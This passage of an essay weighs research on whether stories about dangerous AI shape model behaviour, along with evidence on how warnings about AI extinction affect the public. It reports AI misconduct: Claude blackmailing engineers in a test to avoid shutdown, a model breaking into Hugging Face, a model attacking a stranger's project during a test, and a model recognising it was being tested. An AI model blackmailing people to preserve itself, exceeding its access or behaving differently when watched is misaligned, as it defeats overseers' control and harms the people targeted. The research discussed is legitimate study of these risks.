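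A more thorough experiment came a year later. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a small language model almost from scratch, changing only what they read about AI. One version read ordinary web text. Two others also read millions of invented documents, about 1% of their training text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. For the fourth, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. Some of the questions matched situations in the invented documents, and others came from a textbook that the documents didn't cover. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad action, before any training to be helpful and safe:

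| Training text | Matched questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad AI had little effect. They raised the rate of bad choices by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. Each question had two options, so picking at random would give the bad action half the time. Even on the matched questions, the model trained on these stories chose the bad action only slightly more often than that.

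Filtering made a larger difference, which suggests that ordinary talk about AI does push models towards bad choices. But the filter removed about 9% of the documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about other sinister non-human characters, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, at roughly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), would be about one part in five million of the text these models learned from. A commenter on Turner's post also argued that self-censorship by people who write about AI risk would remove too little text to matter among trillions of tokens.

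After training to be helpful and safe, the model that had read extra stories of bad AI chose the bad action less often than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. However, the harm lasted in versions where the bad stories came only near the end of the first stage of training. The researchers acknowledge that their models are far less capable than the leading ones, and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than working on a long task.

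In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported results from training a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, on the same documents. Stories of bad AI made the model somewhat worse on questions close to the stories. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on documents about good or bad AI mostly behaved alike, and did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, OpenAI found no consistent difference among the three. The researchers had left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect.

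Anthropic was more willing to blame fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude, in an earlier test, had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model fell back on patterns of AI behaviour it had learned, most likely from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of admirable AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributed the problem mainly to text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

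The experiment is better evidence that good stories improve a model than that dark stories caused its faults. Good stories might help even if the faults came from somewhere else. To show that dark stories were to blame, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without them and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues do offer one suggestive clue, that Claude behaved worse in a test when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario another name. This fits the idea that Claude was playing a character, but doesn't show where the character came from.

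What models learn from such texts may also be easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had a model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, then choose ships for trading voyages. When later training examples fitted both the charter and pure profit-seeking, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of those examples favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. A model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers shifted the other way, from seeking profit 92% of the time to 46%. The study used invented rules rather than stories about dangerous AI, but its results suggest that companies can't rely on stories about well-behaved AI to keep a model well behaved, and that the effects of stories about dangerous AI needn't be permanent.

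If models do copy what they read, their misbehaviour is weaker evidence for the theories that predicted it. Suppose someone thinks a model would resort to blackmail in a test 60% of the time if capable AI naturally seeks power, and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing a model blackmail someone would then favour the power-seeking theory by a likelihood ratio of 3. If she learns that models often imitate stories about blackmail, she might raise the 20% to 50%, which would lower the ratio to 1.2. Like the depositors in Merton's example, the theorists can't count an outcome as proof that they were right if their prediction helped to cause it. A model that learned blackmail from a story would be no less dangerous, however, and imitation probably isn't the whole explanation. Tice and colleagues' models chose the bad action on 31% of the matched questions and 22% of the others even when most discussion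 of AI had been removed from their training text.

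## Does alarming talk do harm, and should speakers say less than they believe?

Critics say warnings about AI distract the public, drive some listeners to despair or violence, and make AI companies richer. Any of these effects, if real, could be a good reason to speak differently. Researchers could test whether warnings cause each of these effects, but so far they have tested only some of them.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

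Six days after Coxon resigned, Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had just joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard didn't think it worth guessing whether they meant it, but she found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

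That growth is some evidence against her argument. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in June and July. Warnings of extinction were already common by then, and they hadn't stopped people from objecting to a local problem, though opposition might have grown even faster without them. Lennard could also answer that the executives spoke up because the opposition worried them, but that would show only that they had a motive to distract people, not that they had succeeded.

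Fear of AI can also lead people to demand action on its present harms. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026) concluded in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

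They then asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Executives do dominate many policy debates, for example, but tobacco and energy executives did too, usually while playing down the risks. Executives' money and position explain their dominance better than talk of extinction does. As for politicians, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

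Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk doesn't have to reduce attention to another. They admit there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about prejudice in a model's answers might spend money on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, but anyone can check the argument. Its weakness is that examples like Newsom's show only that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk. To find out whether they would have done more about deepfakes if nobody had mentioned extinction, we would need to compare people who hear the warnings with similar people who don't.

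Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, compared how different accounts of AI affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024, two with 3,000 people each and one with 4,800. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

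The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is how they changed people's ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
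| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if no effect were real, they should expect three or four to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was still clearly significant. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (adjusted P of 0.051) and didn't recur in the third study. Averaging the two results for impact gives a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

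Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted this result. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcing it with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom".

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not what newspapers print or how legislators spend their time. A parliamentary committee that holds a hearing on extinction may have to cancel one on fraud, even if every member remains just as worried about fraud. Swoboda and colleagues cite some evidence on this wider question, including search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations, which suggests that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. This evidence is reassuring but much weaker than an experiment.

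If talk of extinction did crowd out other risks, people could respond by talking more about those risks. The headline of a 2023 *Nature* editorial instead told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that we should care about both kinds of risk, since governments will have to regulate both and decisions made now may limit what they can do later.

Ball complains more specifically that doomers' stories shift responsibility away from companies. Many reports said that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that people had turned off its usual safeguards and accidentally left it a route to the internet. This is a good objection to the words "gone rogue". A speaker can answer it by saying what the company did wrong, and she need not lower her estimate of the danger, because carelessness at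 a leading AI company is also worrying.

### Do warnings make people give up?

Several of Coxon's critics worried that he had left people anxious and helpless. They offered no measurements, and the closest evidence is about other things. The worry still sounds plausible, since a person who expects to die whatever she does has little reason to write to her representative.

Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) measured how people felt about a scenario in which AI takes people's jobs. About 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, while a smaller share seemed resigned and thought it was too late to stop it. So fear and resignation are different reactions, and at least for jobs, fear is more common. The poll doesn't show how people react to the prospect of extinction.

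In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action. In their view, people push away thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the story to their own lives. Citing tests of messages on 1,063 people, they say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

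Their advice may well be right for someone who wants to raise concern about AI in general, but it is riskier for someone whose main fear is extinction. If she wins people over by talking about jobs, they will probably ask for retraining schemes and limits on layoffs rather than the treaty she wants. She would also be giving the public a reason that isn't her own.

To find out whether warnings cause despair, researchers could show one group a warning of extinction, show another the same warning along with something useful they could do about it, and show a third neither. They would then have to follow everyone for several weeks, because how people feel a minute after reading a headline is weak evidence of whether they have given up.

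### Do warnings lead to violence?

Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They say he then went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told reporters that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

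In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, sees this attack as part of a pattern. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Her examples are the Islamic State, the anti-technology bomber Theodore Kaczynski, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The Spectator also argued that apocalyptic reasoning gives people license to act in extreme ways.

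This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Abrams chose her cases because they ended in violence, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to it. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, hardly any of whom attack anyone. Their belief might still make violence slightly more likely. To measure this, researchers would need to know how often people with and without such beliefs turn violent, and how many of the violent believers would have been violent anyway, as a man in acute psychosis might have been over something else.

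The data for such a study don't exist yet. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) reports that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism. He reviews attacks and plots from November 2025 to April 2026, most of them by anarchists. Anarchists set fire to a building site for an AI campus near Paris over its alleged links to surveillance and war, and cut off power to 45,000 homes in Berlin in a protest against fossil fuels and data centres. Someone shot at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis, reportedly because of a planned data centre. The attack on Altman's home is the only one Lubrano connects to fears of extinction from AI, although he thinks much of the movement shares a wider sense of apocalypse.

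Other research suggests similar proportions. *Beyond Misuse* builds on Lubrano's division of grievances against technology into material harms such as lost jobs, loss of meaning and identity, and threats to humanity or nature. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, found that most of the violent rhetoric concerned attacks on data centres, and that local officials were often targets of abuse. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, the Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts, but these were a small fraction of the discussion.

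If the risk of violence is a reason for people who fear AI to speak carefully, it is also a reason for people who promote AI to do so. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) quotes experts who warn that people can become desperate when they hear that AI will transform their lives and that nothing can stop it. An executive who says that AI will inevitably take half of all office jobs might provoke someone as easily as Hubinger did.

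A high estimate of the danger does not justify violence either. Someone who fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's book would have to conclude that killing one executive would leave the other companies building something just as deadly, and would probably make governments less willing to listen. Speakers can say this plainly, and groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. According to Fortune, one of these groups, PauseAI, said that the suspect had no role in it and had posted about 34 messages on its forum, none of which explicitly called for violence.

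Speakers can also be specific about what they want people to do. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that the suspect wrote months before the attack that it was "time to actually act". Many peaceful campaigners write the same thing. A speaker who says that time is running out but doesn't mention a law, a protest or a vote leaves each listener to decide what acting means.

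### Do warnings attract investors?

Marcus, Ball and the *Nature* editorial all suggest that frightening talk helps AI companies raise money, but none of them measured this. Funding for generative AI did grow alongside the warnings, rising nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, according to 2024 AI Index figures quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. They found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth, and they offer a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and alarmed people who worry about AI.

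Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026, whereas a sales pitch should make them rise. But a few days of share prices are very weak evidence, because many other things move markets and private investors may react differently from the public.

It would be fairly easy to study whether alarming talk attracts investment. Researchers could show professional investors the same business plan with and without a warning that the technology might kill everyone, then ask how much they would invest. Until someone runs such a study, a speaker has no good reason to withhold an honest estimate for fear of attracting investment to OpenAI.

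### What happens after a false alarm?

Many people worry that warnings about AI will make the public stop listening, like the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf. The evidence on this from weather forecasting is mixed.

In a 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places where more of the warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States for a 2019 study and found that people had little idea how often warnings in their county were wrong. The actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took shelter.

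A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn is more useful to someone deciding how to phrase a warning. Participants decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Making the false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

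Stating probabilities also makes it clear what would count as a false alarm about AI. If someone says that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030 and it doesn't, listeners will be right to trust her less. But if she says there is a 10% chance, she also thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. When it doesn't, she should revise her belief about the danger, but her forecast was not necessarily a bad one. The fear of crying wolf is therefore a good reason not to state a 10% belief as a certainty, but a poor reason to keep quiet about it.

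A speaker can also lose credibility by having little to say when asked for her reasons. Ball describes CNN asking Coxon how AI could cause our extinction. Coxon cited the OpenAI hacking incident, and Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" A speaker who plans to frighten millions of people should be ready to explain every step of her argument.

### The price of softening

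A speaker can soften an alarming claim in several ways. She can use a calmer tone, choose a better moment or explain what people can do, without saying anything untrue. She can leave out her probability estimate, which is honest but less informative. Or she can give a lower figure than the one she believes, which is a lie even if she means it kindly.

Abrams asks only for a change in manner. She thinks it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about the risks, and she quotes with approval Amodei's call for a sober, fact-based discussion. Someone could follow this advice and still put the risk at 10% or 50%.

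A speaker might do more good by understating her estimate of the risk if her real one would cause panic, ruin her influence or give a company an excuse to write its own regulations. But she would have to be confident about those effects, and the evidence for most of them is thin. She would also be making other people's decisions for them. Suppose a government thinks a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. Ten experts each put the risk at 10%, but they all say 2% to avoid alarming anybody. The government does nothing, although it would have acted on their real estimates.

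Listeners can't correct for experts softening their estimates, because some experts do it and others don't. Once the practice becomes known, people who hear an expert say 2% can't tell whether she believes 2% or has divided 10% by five. They will also have less reason to believe an expert who honestly says that a particular danger is tiny.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that NASA managers put the space shuttle's risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued for hours against launching. The company's managers agreed with them at first, then gave in after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Engineers can also be wrong, and launches that went well despite their objections are easily forgotten. But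 the people who decide whether to launch need to know what the engineers think.

### Do hedges make people stop listening?

Defenders of plain speech also argue from how groups work. Someone who makes a claim in a meeting reports a belief and also asks for the group's attention. If nobody objects, others start to build on the claim. People can raise only so many surprising claims before the group tires of them, so most groups never discuss most of what their members believe.

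On this account, a hedge weakens the bid without making the belief clearer. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her company's monitoring system has a serious fault. She says, "I'm not sure, but possibly there's a problem with the monitoring." She wants her colleagues to take a one-in-five chance seriously, but they think she hardly believes what she is saying, and they move on. If checking the system costs 5 and missing the fault would cost 100, this is a mistake, because checking is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. She would have done better to say, "The monitoring is probably fine, but there's a one-in-five chance it has a serious fault, and we need to check before we launch."

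On the same argument, selective calls for humility are an unequal demand for rigour. Believing a claim less is a normal response when somebody shows that it is weak. But when nobody has shown this and people ask for humility about that claim alone, they reduce its influence without having to refute it. A company that asks Hubinger to be humbler about the 10% figure should accept the same request about its own statement that its models are safe.

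In this view, speakers should aim to be precise about where their confidence comes from. Listeners can learn something useful from "I read the logs myself", "a colleague I trust told me" or "I have a strong feeling about this from years of working on it". They learn almost nothing from "Of course, I could be wrong", since that is true of everyone.

Critics have some good replies. If it is hard to know things, some general modesty is correct, and it can make people quicker to change their minds even when it doesn't show which belief to change. Humble people also don't have to be equally humble about everything. A person can doubt herself in private while speaking forthrightly in public, though this comes close to pretending.

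The claim about how groups interpret hedges also rests mostly on personal observation, although the experiments on advisers described earlier give it some support. And if everyone stopped hedging to win more attention, nobody would gain any, because a group can discuss only so much. Speaking with certainty works best for people who save it for what matters. A researcher who has sounded certain about every new model for five years will struggle to get people to listen when she discovers a real fault.

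In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares draws on his own experience to defend plain speech. He argues that listeners notice how a speaker feels about what she is saying. If she seems embarrassed to think that AI might kill everyone, they will find the idea embarrassing too, but they are more likely to see it as an obvious and serious problem if she treats it as one. He urges people who work on AI policy to say what they believe.

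This is good advice about tone, but it would work just as well for someone who is wrong. It doesn't require a speaker to share Soares's near-certainty, since someone who believes there is a 15% chance of extinction can say "15%" without embarrassment. Trippenbach and colleagues would presumably add that speaking bravely about extinction may not get people to act.

### Rewriting two bad warnings

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2036, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Her estimate is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. On television she says, "AI is going to kill us all within ten years." In front of a parliamentary committee she loses her nerve and says, "I'm no expert on policy, but it may be worth considering whether advanced AI could possibly pose some risks." Nobody who heard either statement could guess that she meant 15%. She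 could have said this to both audiences:

> I think there's about a 15% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. Companies are trying to build systems far more capable than we are, and nobody has a reliable way to set those systems' goals. This July, a leading model attacked a stranger's software project during a test, though nobody had asked it to. I'm least sure of the timing. I give superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2036. If progress stalled for the next two years, I'd cut that to 10%, which would lower my extinction estimate to 5%. But a 15% risk is far too high, and governments should agree on limits before anyone builds superintelligence.

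She doesn't apologise or exaggerate. Her doubt is about something specific, so a listener who thinks superintelligence is much further away, or much closer, can see how to adjust the 15%. Jake Gold might still call that number made up, but he could now dispute the 30% or the 50%.

The probability comes in the first sentence because journalists may not quote the second. The summary of *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026), an article on Coxon's resignation, quoted his warning and said that a senior colleague had publicly agreed, but left out Hubinger's figure. A qualification that comes three paragraphs after the frightening part will reach far fewer people.

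An executive who says "our model is safe" needs the same treatment. Suppose her company has run 1,500 tests in which the model could have attacked an outsider, and it never did. If it attacked in one run out of 500, the chance of seeing no attacks would be (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. She could say:

> Our model didn't attack anyone in 1,500 tests, so I'm confident it attacks someone in fewer than one in 500 runs under conditions like these. I'm much less sure about real use, because in a third of those tests the model suspected we were testing it. We're now designing tests it can't recognise, and we won't let it work unsupervised on the open internet until we have the results.
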